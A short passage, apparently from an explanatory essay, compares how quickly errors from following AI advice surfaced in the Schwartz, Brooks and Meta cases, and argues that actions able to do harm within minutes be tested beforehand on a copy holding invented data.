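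The feedback was faster and clearer than in the other cases. Schwartz's error took 12 weeks to come out in full and Brooks's took about three, while Meta's lasted about two hours. Even so, the check came too late, because the change had already taken effect on real data. An action that can do harm within minutes should be checked beforehand. The employee could have tried the advice on a copy of the system that contained only invented data, and had a colleague confirm who could see that data.
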